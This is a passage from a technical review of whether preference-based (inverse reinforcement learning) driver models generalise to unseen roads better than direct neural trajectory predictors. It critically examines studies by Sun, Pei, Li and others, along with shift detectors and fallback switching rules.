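Finally, the planner needs an accurate model of how other drivers will respond. Someone who wants to merge can indicate and move over in a town where drivers make room, but has to wait, with the same preferences, in a town where they close the gap. A planner that uses the first town's reactions will predict a merge in the second that does not happen. An hour of footage from the second town could correct this, as in the set-up that Hao and colleagues study, but a direct predictor could learn from the same footage.

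## What happened when both kinds of model were tested on the same unseen roads?

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether inferred preferences carry over to new situations. They trained a direct predictor and a preference-based predictor (the planner) on the same recordings, then tested both on exits, maps and noisy tracks that were not in the training data. The direct predictor was more accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, its error more than quadrupled in all three tests, while the planner's error rose by less than a third.

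### Three shifts in the INTERACTION data

Sun and colleagues cut recordings from the INTERACTION dataset into snippets of 40 time steps. Each predictor received the first 10 steps and had to predict the other 30, which is three seconds at the dataset's ten steps per second.

The direct predictor was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older type of network that processes a track one step at a time and carries a memory forward. It encoded each vehicle's track separately, then pooled the encodings so that neighbours could influence the prediction. It output a single trajectory, with a position and a spread for each future step. The planner used the reward described earlier, with weights learned from the same snippets. Both predictors had the true reference path.

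In the new-exits test, every training vehicle left through the same exit lane, while the test vehicles took all the available routes. In the new-maps test, the models trained on all the routes on the first map and were tested on other maps. In the noise test, the training data covered every map, and the researchers added random errors to the observed tracks at test time. The table gives ADE in metres. "Familiar" means held-back data that resemble the training data.

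| Test | LSTM, familiar | LSTM, shifted | Planner, familiar | Planner, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.53 | 2.96 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Noisy input | 0.36 | 7.09 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

A predictor that follows the right path but gets the speed wrong by half a metre per second would have an ADE of about 0.8 metres over three seconds. For a car travelling at 8 metres per second, a heading error of 14 degrees would produce an ADE of about 3 metres over the same time.

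Which predictor is better overall depends on how often a car meets unfamiliar situations. On these figures, a car limited to one predictor would do better with the planner if more than 42% of situations were on new maps. The break-even point is about 8% for new exits and about 7% for noisy input.

The two predictors also failed in different ways. On familiar data, many of the LSTM's failures came from predicting that vehicles would drive on when they had stopped or slowed for a stop sign or a queue, which is relatively rare in the recordings. The planner handled these cases, but it followed the reference path even in snippets where that path was wrong. It also predicted some unnatural manoeuvres, either because the reward lacked something that drivers care about or because the search stopped at a poor local optimum.

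On new exits, the LSTM sometimes predicted a sharp turn towards the exit it had been trained on, or a path through obstacles. On new maps, some of its trajectories left the road. The planner's trajectories stayed on the road. When the tracks were noisy, however, its estimates of speed and heading were wrong, and in one example it predicted that the vehicle would move much more slowly than it did.

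### How fair was the comparison?

The reference path helped the planner far more than it helped the LSTM. The planner treats the path as a hard constraint, so it can be wrong about timing and small sideways offsets but not about the exit. Sun and colleagues write that the LSTM had the path too, but their description of the network mentions only the vehicles' tracks. The sharp turns towards the old exit suggest that the LSTM made little use of the path. In the new-exits test, it did not need the path to predict the exit during training, because all the training vehicles were heading for the same one.

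A fairer test would have had the LSTM predict distance along the path and sideways offset, as the planner does. That network could not have predicted the wrong exit either, so the planner's advantage may not come from inferring preferences at all.

A car on the road also has to predict the path. To take made-up figures, if it picked the wrong path 20% of the time on new maps and the planner's ADE in those cases was 6 metres, the planner's average error would rise from 1.06 to 2.05 metres, worse than the LSTM's 1.69. The planner's lead on new maps therefore depends on how accurately the path is predicted.

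The new-exits test also had only 1,948 training examples, which is plenty for a reward with a few weights but very little for a neural network. The new-maps test had 39,764 examples and seems the fairest of the three. In that test, the planner's error was 37% lower than the LSTM's, compared with 73% lower in the new-exits test.

The noise test is the hardest to interpret. The noise had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, presumably in metres. A nonzero mean shifts the whole track about half a metre in one direction, whereas ordinary sensor jitter averages out. The LSTM's input positions are relative to the vehicle's last observed position, so a constant offset should largely cancel.

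The remaining jitter looks small, but it causes large errors in speed. If each position has an independent error of 0.1 metres and there are ten positions per second, the speed calculated between consecutive positions is typically wrong by 1.4 metres per second. The LSTM had trained only on clean tracks. Adding noise to them is an obvious remedy, but this test does not show how much of the 7.09 metres would have remained.

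Sun and colleagues call both of their predictors very basic. They expect better networks and training to reduce the errors but think the underlying problem is unlikely to go away. Later results fit that expectation, as modern direct predictors still did worse in unfamiliar settings, but by much less than the LSTM. The LSTM's error rose by 361% on new maps, while the four transformers in the ControlledShifts benchmark did 17% worse on unusual road layouts, and MTR's error on Argoverse 2 was 75% higher than that of a version trained there. The comparison is loose because the newer scores use the best of six candidate predictions and come from different roads. Still, the planner's 29% increase in error on new maps no longer looks exceptionally small beside them.

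The study reports one result per predictor and test, with no repeated training runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. It also measures only displacement, so it does not show how often either predictor's trajectories hit another vehicle. I would therefore trust the direction of the result on new maps most, and the size of the gap in the noise test least.

### No replication with modern networks

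As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of this comparison with a modern network. Pei and colleagues come close with a hybrid predictor, but they show how it responds to a changed drivable area only through examples.

The most similar study uses the same dataset, with a much milder shift between training and test data. In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) trained models on recordings of two westbound lanes of a 175-metre stretch of Chinese highway and tested them on the eastbound lanes. Their preference-based model assumes that a driver prefers certain traffic states, keeps updating a belief about the current state, and picks accelerations that bring the preferred states closer and reduce uncertainty. The probability of each action has the same exponential form as in maximum-entropy IRL.

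Wei and colleagues compared the preference-based model with two behaviour-cloning networks and the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula. The preference-based model predicted drivers' accelerations significantly better than the formula, but it was only about as accurate as the networks in three of four evaluations. These results don't show the large advantage that Sun and colleagues found. However, driving in the opposite direction on the same road is hardly an unseen situation. Wei and colleagues also withheld the driver's own speed from the networks to prevent them from learning a shortcut, which removed one of the main reasons to expect direct prediction to fail.

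### When should a car switch to the planner?

Since the LSTM did better on familiar data and the planner on unfamiliar data, Sun and colleagues also asked whether a car could use the LSTM by default and switch to the planner when the LSTM is likely to be wrong. They compared four ways to decide:

- **Ensemble disagreement.** Train five copies of the LSTM from different random starting points, and switch when the variance of their predicted final positions exceeds a threshold.
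- **A GAN discriminator.** A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce fake data and a discriminator to tell fake from real. The car switches when the discriminator labels the observed tracks as fake.
- **A classifier of bad predictions.** Train a network on the scene, the observed tracks and the LSTM's prediction. The training label is "bad" if the prediction's ADE was more than two standard deviations above the average.
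- **Online checking.** Wait for 5 or 30 steps of the vehicle's actual motion, and switch if the LSTM had given that motion a low probability.

The table gives the ADE in metres on the shifted data. The researchers report no GAN result for new maps.

| Method | New exits | New maps | Noisy input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM only | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Planner only | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
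| GAN discriminator | 0.91 | – | 1.46 |
| Classifier | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Online, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Online, 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The classifier beat the planner on new exits and new maps, so the LSTM must still have been the better predictor in many unfamiliar scenes. On familiar data, the classifier was almost as accurate as the LSTM alone. In the new-maps experiment, its error on familiar data was 0.372 metres, compared with 0.367 for the LSTM, so using the classifier would lower the average error if even one situation in 200 were on a new map.

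The ensemble missed errors because its five LSTMs often made the same mistake. They shared a design and a training set, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the usual training procedure pushes networks towards similar solutions even from different starting points. If all five predict the old exit and end within 20 centimetres of each other, the variance is tiny, even though the vehicle may end up 10 metres away. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers measured disagreement.

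In the new-exits test, the ensemble judged 83% of predictions correctly and the classifier 85%, but the resulting errors were 1.27 metres for the ensemble and 0.68 metres for the classifier. Accuracy doesn't show how serious the ensemble's mistakes were, because a prediction that is slightly too far off counts the same as one that crosses a traffic island.

The GAN had a different weakness. Sun and colleagues trained it only on the vehicles' past motion, because generating whole traffic scenes is difficult. A car approaching a new exit may move just like one approaching a familiar exit, in which case the discriminator can't tell the two apart.

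The classifier worked on new roads even though it had trained only on familiar ones. The LSTM failed often enough in training for the classifier to learn to recognise typical bad predictions, such as a car leaving the road or driving past a stop sign. These errors look much the same on any road. The classifier would probably miss a wrong prediction that looks plausible, such as one where a driver yields but in reality goes first.

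With 30 steps of observed motion, online checking identified every bad prediction. But 30 steps is the whole prediction period, so the check finishes too late for the car to use the result. This finding is best read as a limit on what switching between these two predictors could achieve. Checking after 5 steps takes half a second, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres. The shorter check was less reliable, and in two of the three tests always using the planner would have been slightly or clearly better. Sun and colleagues recommend online checking as a backup to a faster method.

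### Switching with current networks

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, tried switching from MTR and Wayformer, two of the transformers discussed earlier, to a fallback rule that assumes the vehicle keeps its current velocity. A second network, the router, scores each candidate trajectory based on the scene, and the car uses the one with the higher score.

For each training scene, the researchers compare the transformer's prediction and the constant-velocity prediction with the recording, and train the router to score the closer one higher. They do this while the transformer is still learning. Early in training, the transformer makes many bad predictions, so the router gets examples of failure that a finished transformer would rarely produce on its training data.

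Li and colleagues then trained on Waymo data and tested on Argoverse, and vice versa. The table gives minADE in metres for the version with MTR.

| Predictor | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR only | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity only | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switching on ensemble variance | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Learned router | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |

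The router beat both of its candidates in both directions, and results with Wayformer were nearly identical. But most of the gain on Argoverse came from the simple rule. Using that rule everywhere would have cut the error from 6.85 to 3.27 metres, and the router lowered the error by only a further 7%. On Waymo, the router's error was 12% lower than MTR's. In both directions, the router's error was still about six or seven times that of an MTR trained on the test dataset, because the router can only choose between its candidates' predictions.

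Ensemble variance also worked badly here for deciding when to switch from MTR to the simple rule. Using the variance across three copies of MTR meant keeping MTR too often on Argoverse, where the simple rule was better on average, and switching away too often on Waymo data, where MTR was better. Two studies with very different networks have found that disagreement between copies is a poor guide to when a trajectory predictor is wrong, at least when the copies differ only in their random initial weights.

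MTR's errors in this study are surprisingly large. In the UniTraj experiments, an MTR trained on Waymo data had a BrierFDE of 3.63 metres on Argoverse 2, while Li and colleagues report a minFDE of 12.9 metres on the original Argoverse. The datasets differ, but a gap this large suggests that something other than driving behaviour, such as how the tracks were prepared, may be involved. If so, the router was partly learning to compensate for a data problem.

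In the study, a constant-velocity rule with no preferences and no map beat a leading transformer on unfamiliar data, which also complicates the case for preferences. Sun and colleagues did not test such a rule, so their results do not show how much of the planner's stability a simpler fallback would have matched.

In a simulator that Baidu built to train and test self-driving software (*Apollo World*, 2026), a neural network drives the simulated traffic. At each update, hand-written checks test the network's output for problems such as collisions, stalling and leaving the drivable area. If a check fails, a planner takes over until the network's output passes again. The planner balances agreement with the network against safe distances, road rules, progress and smoothness, and its output must pass the same checks. These checks cover much the same signs as the classifier learned from data,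 and they are also weak at catching mistakes that look plausible.

### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

Other researchers try to detect the shift rather than judge whether a particular prediction is bad. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, start from the observation that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce unusual gradients. A gradient describes how strongly the training loss would push the network's internal values to change. Computing the loss normally requires the vehicle's future motion, which is not yet known when the prediction is made.

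They get around this by splitting the observed track in two. A separate decoder predicts the second half from the first, and the car can check that prediction immediately. The unfamiliarity score is the size of the gradient at the decoder's last layer. The original predictor's encoder stays frozen, so the predictor's forecasts do not change. Computing the score takes 3 or 4 milliseconds.

The usual measure for such scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shifted scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. On Shifts, a dataset whose test scenes include new cities and new kinds of precipitation, the gradient score reached 71.0%. The best earlier method reached 56.8%, and the dataset's own baselines reached between 50.9% and 52.8%. Using the size of the loss instead of its gradient gave 51%, so nearly all the useful information seems to come from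 the gradient.

De Vita and colleagues also removed certain manoeuvres from the Argoverse training data and tested whether the score could detect them. The AUROC was 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for trajectories above the median top speed. However, the results varied more between runs, and the unfamiliar manoeuvres often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the method's assumption. The researchers attribute this to unstable training after so much data was removed. This would be a serious problem in a car, because its software must be set in advance to trigger the alarm at either high or low scores.

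The score did much better in a driving simulator, where it had to distinguish 1,000 safe episodes from 1,000 that ended in a collision one second later. It reached 96.1% at intersections, compared with 67.9% for the best alternative, and 95.8% at roundabouts, compared with 91.1%. At merges, every method scored above 99%. The score was monitoring a simulated car's own driving policy, so the test provides little evidence about how well it predicts people. One second is also short notice, since a car at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time but needs more than 22 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

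Even a perfect shift detector would not necessarily be the best way to choose between the planner and the LSTM. On new maps, it would use the planner for every scene, giving an ADE of 1.06 metres. The classifier of bad predictions reached 0.74 metres because it kept the LSTM's prediction in unfamiliar scenes where that prediction did not look wrong.

### Delay against false alarms

A third approach extends online checking by monitoring a stream of prediction errors over time. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) treats this as a trade-off between how long the monitor takes to notice a shift and how often it raises a false alarm. The standard tool is a running total called CUSUM:

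Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(g(eₜ) / f(eₜ)))

eₜ is the latest prediction error, f is the distribution of errors in familiar conditions and g is the distribution after a shift. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. Suppose errors average 0.5 metres in familiar conditions and 1.5 metres after a shift, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. An error of 1.5 metres then adds 2 to the total, and an error of 0.5 metres subtracts 2. With a threshold of 6, three large errors in a row trigger an alarm, but a small error cancels out a single large one.

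Prediction errors also rise in ordinary driving, for example when a car leaves a quiet motorway for a busy junction. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) therefore models low-error and high-error modes, each with its own threshold. Its monitor detected the shift after an average of 8.2 steps when it had the correct distribution of shifted errors and 12.4 when it did not, with similar false-alarm rates. The method took 5.1 milliseconds, compared with 38.7 for an ensemble.

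In simulated error streams that switched between the two modes, the separate thresholds cut the delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. False alarms came about 2,200 steps apart, which is under four minutes at ten steps per second. A car in traffic also has many vehicles to monitor. If the monitor uses ADE, the true delay is longer than these figures, because the ADE of a three-second prediction is unknown until the three seconds are over.

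*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) compares pairs of consecutive errors with those from familiar driving, so that the monitor can also react to a change in how often the modes alternate. The monitor needs no assumption about what shifted errors look like. Its AUROC was 93% on motorway data, 89% on mixed urban data and 84% on dense traffic in Beijing. The reported delays of about 17 steps are hard to reconcile with a method that decides at the end of each 50-step block, though a sliding-window version the paper mentions may explain them.

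Both studies created the shifts by making small changes to the observed tracks. In the 2026 study, these changes averaged half a metre and raised ADE by 148%. The tests are therefore closer to the noise experiment than to a test on a new road, and they do not show how quickly the monitors would detect an unfamiliar roundabout.

When set to catch 95% of the shifted cases, the 2026 monitor also raised an alarm in 24% of familiar cases on motorways and 39% in Beijing. If 1% of situations are shifted, fewer than one alarm in 25 would be correct even on motorways. Combining the motorway figures with the errors of the LSTM and the planner in the new-maps test gives a rough estimate that needless switches would add about 0.11 metres to the average error, while correct ones would remove less than 0.01 metres. The average would still understate the value of correct switches if they tended to come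 just before a collision.

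## Do neural networks that learn a reward generalise better?

A hybrid predictor builds a learned reward into the network, so the car needs no rule for switching between two models. GoIRL, by Pei and colleagues, assigns rewards to the road ahead and plans over them for each prediction. Other hybrids use the reward only in training, and the trained network then maps observed motion to a trajectory much as a direct predictor does. The argument that stable preferences produce sensible new plans on a new road applies to GoIRL, but it doesn't obviously apply to these other hybrids.

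### How GoIRL plans

GoIRL represents the road both as a graph of short lane segments, each linked to the segments before, after and beside it, and as a set of points spaced a metre apart over the drivable area. Like other recent predictors, it uses networks to combine this information with the recent tracks of the vehicles.

The feature adaptor then copies the combined features into the grid on which GoIRL plans. Cells outside the drivable area get zeros. The network compresses the grid from 100 by 100 cells to 25 by 25 before it assigns rewards and runs the value iteration described earlier.

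GoIRL then samples 600 plans, each a sequence of cells. For each plan, another network takes the features and rewards along the route as input and outputs six control points, which define a smooth curve. GoIRL groups the curves into six clusters for Argoverse, and a final network adjusts each cluster's trajectory using the finer map features. Each trajectory's probability combines the share of sampled plans in its cluster with a trained classifier's confidence.

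Pei and colleagues fit the curve and adjustment networks to recorded positions, correcting only the closest candidate, as RetroMotion does. The failures they show include errors in predicted speed, which the reward grid does not represent, and a lane change that the model did not predict.

### Scores on the standard benchmarks

The table gives results on the Argoverse test set. The confidence penalty is the (1 − p)² term in BrierFDE.

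| Model | minFDE6 (m) | Confidence penalty | BrierFDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPT | 1.057 | 0.625 | 1.682 |
| QCNet | 1.067 | 0.626 | 1.693 |
| GoIRL, several models combined | 1.126 | 0.569 | 1.695 |
| Wayformer | 1.162 | 0.579 | 1.741 |
| GoIRL, single model | 1.173 | 0.623 | 1.796 |
| DSP | 1.219 | 0.639 | 1.858 |

GoIRL's combined version scores about the same as the strongest direct predictors. Its closest trajectory ends slightly further from the true endpoint than theirs, but it makes up the difference by giving that trajectory a higher probability. Its penalty of 0.569 corresponds to a probability of roughly 25%, compared with 21% for QCNet.

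In Pei and colleagues' comparison on nuScenes, GoIRL had the lowest error, with a minADE of 0.86 metres over five candidates. The next best model had 1.02, and P2T, an older IRL predictor that reads the map as an image, had 1.45. P2T also learns a reward, so GoIRL's large improvement over it must come from something else, such as the lane graph or the trajectory networks.

These scores show that learning a reward need not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. They give little evidence about performance on unseen roads, especially on nuScenes, where most standard test samples lie close to a training sample.

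### Blocking the road

Pei and colleagues tested generalisation by editing the map. Their motivating example is a T-junction where a driver can go straight on or turn left, and the recorded driver goes straight. If a temporary barrier later closes the road ahead, a predictor should predict a left turn instead.

The GoIRL paper relabelled a patch of open road as undrivable in a recorded Argoverse scene and compared each model's predictions before and after the change. The researchers tested only one supervised model, DSP, because they knew of no other that used drivable area as an input. GoIRL's new trajectories avoided the closed patch, but DSP failed to adapt, and its predictions no longer made sense in the edited scene. GoIRL also avoided closed areas in further examples from other scenes.

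All of this evidence consists of pictures. There is no count of edited scenes and no measure of how often either model's trajectories crossed a closed patch, which would have been easy to obtain over a few hundred scenes. Displacement error cannot measure how well the models avoid the barrier, because no recorded driver met it. On this basis, the conference abstract claims better generalisation than "existing supervised models", although the pictures show only one such model.

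DSP and GoIRL both had access to the drivable area, and GoIRL's encoder largely follows DSP's, so access alone does not explain the result. But GoIRL uses the information in a way that suits this test. Every training scene contains verges and buildings, whose cells are blank (filled with zeros), and recorded drivers almost never enter them. The reward network therefore has many examples from which to learn to give blank cells a low reward. Closing a patch of road adds more blank cells, so the edited scene is a new arrangement of the kinds of cells the network saw in training.

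Planning lets the model respond to the closed patch, but how strongly it responds depends on what the reward network learned about blank cells. As a made-up example, suppose the total reward is −1 for going straight and −2 for turning left, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the network lowers the reward for going straight by 5 because of the closed patch, the probability of going straight falls to about 2% and the probability of turning left rises to about 98%. If the network lowers the reward by only 1, the two options are equally likely, and half the sampled plans still run into the barrier.

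A fairer control would be a direct predictor that uses the same grid with the same cells set to zero, or DSP with every trajectory through a closed cell removed. If either did as well as GoIRL, GoIRL's result would not be evidence that learning a reward improves generalisation. The researchers also updated the map by hand, but a car would have to detect the barrier and update its map before GoIRL could respond.

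### A follow-up without a shift test

Pei, Shi and colleagues (2025) developed a related predictor in *Foresight in Motion* that also learns rewards on a grid and samples plans. They say existing predictors are weak in unfamiliar environments, but their main experiments use only the ordinary splits of Argoverse, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes. On nuScenes, their model's minADE was 0.88 metres, about the same as GoIRL's.

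*Foresight in Motion* also tested its model without the reward. On the Argoverse validation set, minFDE6 was 1.01 metres for the full model, 1.49 when an attention block replaced the reward module, and 2.19 with the whole reasoning branch removed. The differences are large, but the reduced versions are weak baselines. Even LaneRCNN, the least accurate direct predictor in the GoIRL comparison, had an error of 1.45 metres on the test set, where the full *Foresight in Motion* model did worse than on the validation set. The experiment shows that this design needs its reward module, but a direct predictor designed without one may not need it.

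### Adding a reward to the training loss

*Generalizable Trajectory Prediction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Mamba-Graph Architecture* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does report prediction errors on unseen roads. This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who built the router. Their predictor encodes the target's past motion, uses attention over a graph of nearby vehicles, and generates the future trajectory with Mamba, a network design that processes a sequence step by step and carries a hidden state forward.

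A second network learns a reward for each combination of vehicle state and movement. The predictor's training loss is

L = mean squared position error − γ log P(predicted trajectory)

where P is the maximum-entropy probability under the learned reward and γ sets how much it counts. Two predictions that are equally far from the recording can therefore receive different penalties. If the learned reward is low for abrupt braking, for example, the prediction with abrupt braking has the higher loss.

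Li and colleagues estimate the normalising sum in P by sampling from the recorded trajectories and treating the driver's choices as uniformly random. The reward is therefore trained to separate recorded movements from other recorded movements, many of them made elsewhere. This comparison is much weaker than the one in Wu and colleagues' method, which generates alternatives for the same driver on the same road.

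The basic predictor also does not use the reward to plan on a new road, so the reward can help there only by changing what the network learns in training.

### From intersections to roundabouts

Li and colleagues trained models on the inD intersections and tested them on the rounD roundabouts. Both datasets are German, so the main change is the road layout and the traffic that goes with it. Each model predicted five seconds of motion from the previous three. The last two rows of the table come from a separate comparison on rounD in the same paper. Errors are in metres.

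| Predictor | Learned reward | ADE, inD | ADE, rounD | FDE, rounD | Miss rate, rounD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-RNN | No | 0.99 | 5.89 | 13.98 | 0.95 |
| mmTransformer | No | 0.95 | 5.36 | 11.79 | 0.92 |
| AppL | Yes | 0.78 | 5.46 | 12.19 | 0.95 |
| Mamba-graph predictor | Yes | 0.70 | 4.72 | 10.27 | 0.94 |
| Constant acceleration | No | – | 4.83 | 16.2 | 0.95 |
| Mamba-graph predictor trained on rounD | Yes | – | 0.91 | 2.78 | 0.43 |

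The Mamba-graph predictor had the lowest error on the roundabouts, 12% below mmTransformer's. But it missed the true endpoint in 94% of cases, slightly more often than mmTransformer, and its average displacement error (ADE) was about five times that of the same design trained on roundabouts.

An untrained rule that assumes constant acceleration had an ADE of 4.83 metres. If the two comparisons use similar test trajectories, the transferred predictor barely beat the rule on ADE. The predictor's advantage was much clearer at the end of the five seconds. The other three networks had a higher ADE than the rule.

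The results for AppL are evidence against learned rewards. This 2019 design also uses IRL to regularise a neural network, though with an older IRL method than maximum entropy. On familiar intersections it beat both networks without a learned reward, but on roundabouts it did slightly worse than mmTransformer. Its crash rate on roundabouts was 0.12, compared with 0.002 for mmTransformer and 0.0007 for the Mamba-graph predictor.

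### The "2.3 times" headline

The abstract claims 2.3 times higher generalisation performance than other baselines. This figure comes from a composite called the cross-scenario adaptability (CSA) score:

CSA = α × (score on familiar data) + (score on unseen data) − β × (relative increase in error)

The scores for familiar and unseen intersections depend on the other models in the comparison. The best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so adding or removing a weak baseline can change the other models' scores. The formula also includes accuracy on familiar intersections, which doesn't measure generalisation.

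The ratio of 2.3 applies to one measure, average path displacement error (APDE), which largely ignores timing errors along the path. On the roundabouts, the Mamba-graph predictor's APDE was 2.42 metres, 9% lower than mmTransformer's 2.67 metres.

The paper gives no values for α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0, the Mamba-graph predictor scores 2.00 on the published APDE figures and the runner-up scores 0.85, a ratio of 2.3. Setting β to 0.1 raises the ratio to 3.1, even though mmTransformer's error grew by a smaller percentage. An engineer cannot tell from either ratio how far off the predictions will be.

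### Removing the reward

Li and colleagues also retrained their predictor without the reward, without the graph of nearby vehicles, and without either. The table gives ADE in metres for models trained on inD.

| Version | inD | rounD |
|---|---|---|
| Full predictor | 0.71 | 4.72 |
| Without the graph | 0.78 | 4.98 |
| Without the reward | 0.72 | 8.64 |
| Without either | 0.83 | 7.03 |

Removing the reward made almost no difference on familiar intersections but raised the error on roundabouts by 83%. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a learned reward can help a neural predictor generalise. An ordinary held-out test would not have shown the effect.

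However, 8.64 metres is far worse than the 5.36 and 5.89 metres of the baselines that never had a reward, and worse even than the 6.49 metres of a constant-velocity rule. Without its reward, the Mamba-graph network seems to generalise unusually badly to new roads, so the reward mostly corrects a weakness that the other networks have to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on Mamba's limited generalisation, and they found that larger versions of their model were more accurate on familiar data but often lost more accuracy elsewhere.

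The graph's effect also depends on the reward. Adding the graph lowered the roundabout error from 4.98 to 4.72 metres when the network had the reward, but raised it from 7.03 to 8.64 metres when it did not. The reward may have stopped the network from relying on patterns between vehicles that hold only at the training intersections, but a simpler penalty, such as one on implausible accelerations, might have done the same. Adding the reward to mmTransformer would show whether it helps a network that is already less fragile. The paper gives only one figure for each version and does not report how much the results vary between training runs.

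### Errors of hundreds of metres on motorways

For larger shifts, Li and colleagues add a driving policy. They train it by reinforcement learning to score well under the learned reward, with a penalty for departing from recorded actions. At test time, the policy takes the predictor's future states and outputs a movement for each step. The method adds these movements in turn to the vehicle's last observed position.

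They tested this on motorways, again without any motorway data in training, and compared it with fine-tuning a small part of the network on recordings from the target dataset. The table gives ADE in metres.

| Test data | Predictor alone | With added policy | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD, motorway | 638 | 291 | 234 |
| exiD, motorway entries and exits | 244 | 90 | 99 |

The policy cut the error by more than half on both datasets and narrowly beat fine-tuning on one of them, but none of these predictions is usable. A car at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in five seconds, so even predicting that it stops instantly would give an ADE of only about 78 metres.

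The pattern of errors also suggests a technical fault. On the intersections, ADE was about a third of FDE, as expected when errors start small and grow. On highD, the predictor alone had an ADE of 638 metres and an FDE of 678, so it must have been hundreds of metres off almost from the start. Mismatched coordinates could cause that. The policy's forecasts begin at the vehicle's last known position, which may account for part of its improvement regardless of the reward. The paper also claims that the method is competitive with fine-tuning, but this is weakly supported because the fine-tuned model it matches is itself 234 metres off.

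### One network trained in two ways

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it trains the same network by behaviour cloning and by adversarial IRL, the method of Fu and colleagues. In adversarial IRL, a discriminator learns to distinguish recorded driving from simulated driving. The driving network then learns by trial and error in a simulator, using the discriminator's output as its reward.

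They trained on DeepScenario, a set of drone recordings made mostly in Germany, and tested on INTERACTION, which adds sites in China and the United States. The model controlled all the simulated traffic for ten seconds, and each vehicle was given its route. The table compares these results with those of models trained on INTERACTION itself, averaged over seven training runs. GraphAIRL is an older network that also learns by adversarial IRL.

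| Model | FDE, trained on INTERACTION | FDE, trained on DeepScenario | Collisions, trained on INTERACTION | Collisions, trained on DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network, adversarial IRL | 8.3 m | 12.6 m | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| New network, behaviour cloning | 10.3 m | 15.6 m | 14.0% | 19.7% |
| GraphAIRL | 8.5 m | 16.1 m | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Constant velocity | 17.4 m | 17.4 m | 22.6% | 22.6% |

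On unfamiliar data, the network with a learned reward was clearly more accurate than its behaviour-cloned counterpart and had far fewer collisions. It had a similar lead on familiar data. The change of dataset raised FDE by 51% for one network and 52% for the other, so learning a reward did not make this network's accuracy less sensitive to the change.

GraphAIRL's FDE rose by 89%, leaving it no more accurate than behaviour cloning. A version with a modified reward did better, at 14.4 metres, but this was still within about one standard deviation of the cloned network's results. Konstantinidis and colleagues credit the new network's transfer to its scene encoding, which describes each vehicle and road element in its own coordinates. But the cloned network had the same encoding, so the encoding was not enough on its own either.

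The gap in collision rates may also partly reflect training in simulation rather than the inferred reward. The IRL-trained networks were trained in a simulator where a crash or a departure from the road ended the run, and the researchers adjusted the reward so that longer runs earned more. The behaviour-cloned network had no such training. An earlier paper, *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025), found much the same gap with no change of location, 0.65% against 10.6%, and attributed it to training in simulation. Comparing the IRL-trained networks with one trained in the simulator on a simple hand-written reward would show how much the inferred reward adds.

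Fu and colleagues' proofs of transfer do not cover this case either, because they apply to rewards that depend only on the situation, and the discriminator here also takes the driver's action as input. At test time, the network follows the policy it has already learned and does not optimise the reward again for the new road.

### New destinations and new countries

Evidence from neighbouring fields is mixed. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how people choose routes and activities, cites neural rewards that predicted routes to unseen destinations. It adds that a reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference without also reflecting a city's congestion or sensor errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of traffic modelling, warns that rewards may not transfer between road geometries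 or traffic densities. The flexibility of a neural reward can be a problem, since Wu and colleagues found that one transferred far worse than rewards that were weighted sums of features.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect only part of the reward to transfer. They split a driver model into a neural "archetype", which they carry from one country to another, and a set of weights for the local driving culture, which they re-estimate for each country. To transfer the model from Germany to China, they recalibrated the weights on 1.33% of the Chinese motorway data, and for the United States they used 2.2%.

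In one example from China, the recalibrated model's time to collision, a measure of how soon two cars would meet at their current speeds, differed from the recorded driver's by 0.9 seconds on average. An LSTM trained on 30% of the local data was off by 3.4 seconds. This suggests that reusing part of a learned driver model can reduce the amount of local data needed. The comparison does not test which family copes better with a shift, because the LSTM was trained in the country where it was tested. A direct comparison would use an LSTM trained in Germany and fine-tuned on the same 1.33%.

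The recordings differ in speed as well as culture. Speeds in the German data mostly lie between 15 and 45 metres per second, while those in the Chinese and American results lie below 25, so the weights may partly reflect congestion. Three of the four acceleration errors reported for the Chinese example are identical to those for the American one. This may be a copying mistake, and it makes the exact figures hard to rely on.

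## Does the advantage come from inferring preferences or from built-in knowledge of driving?

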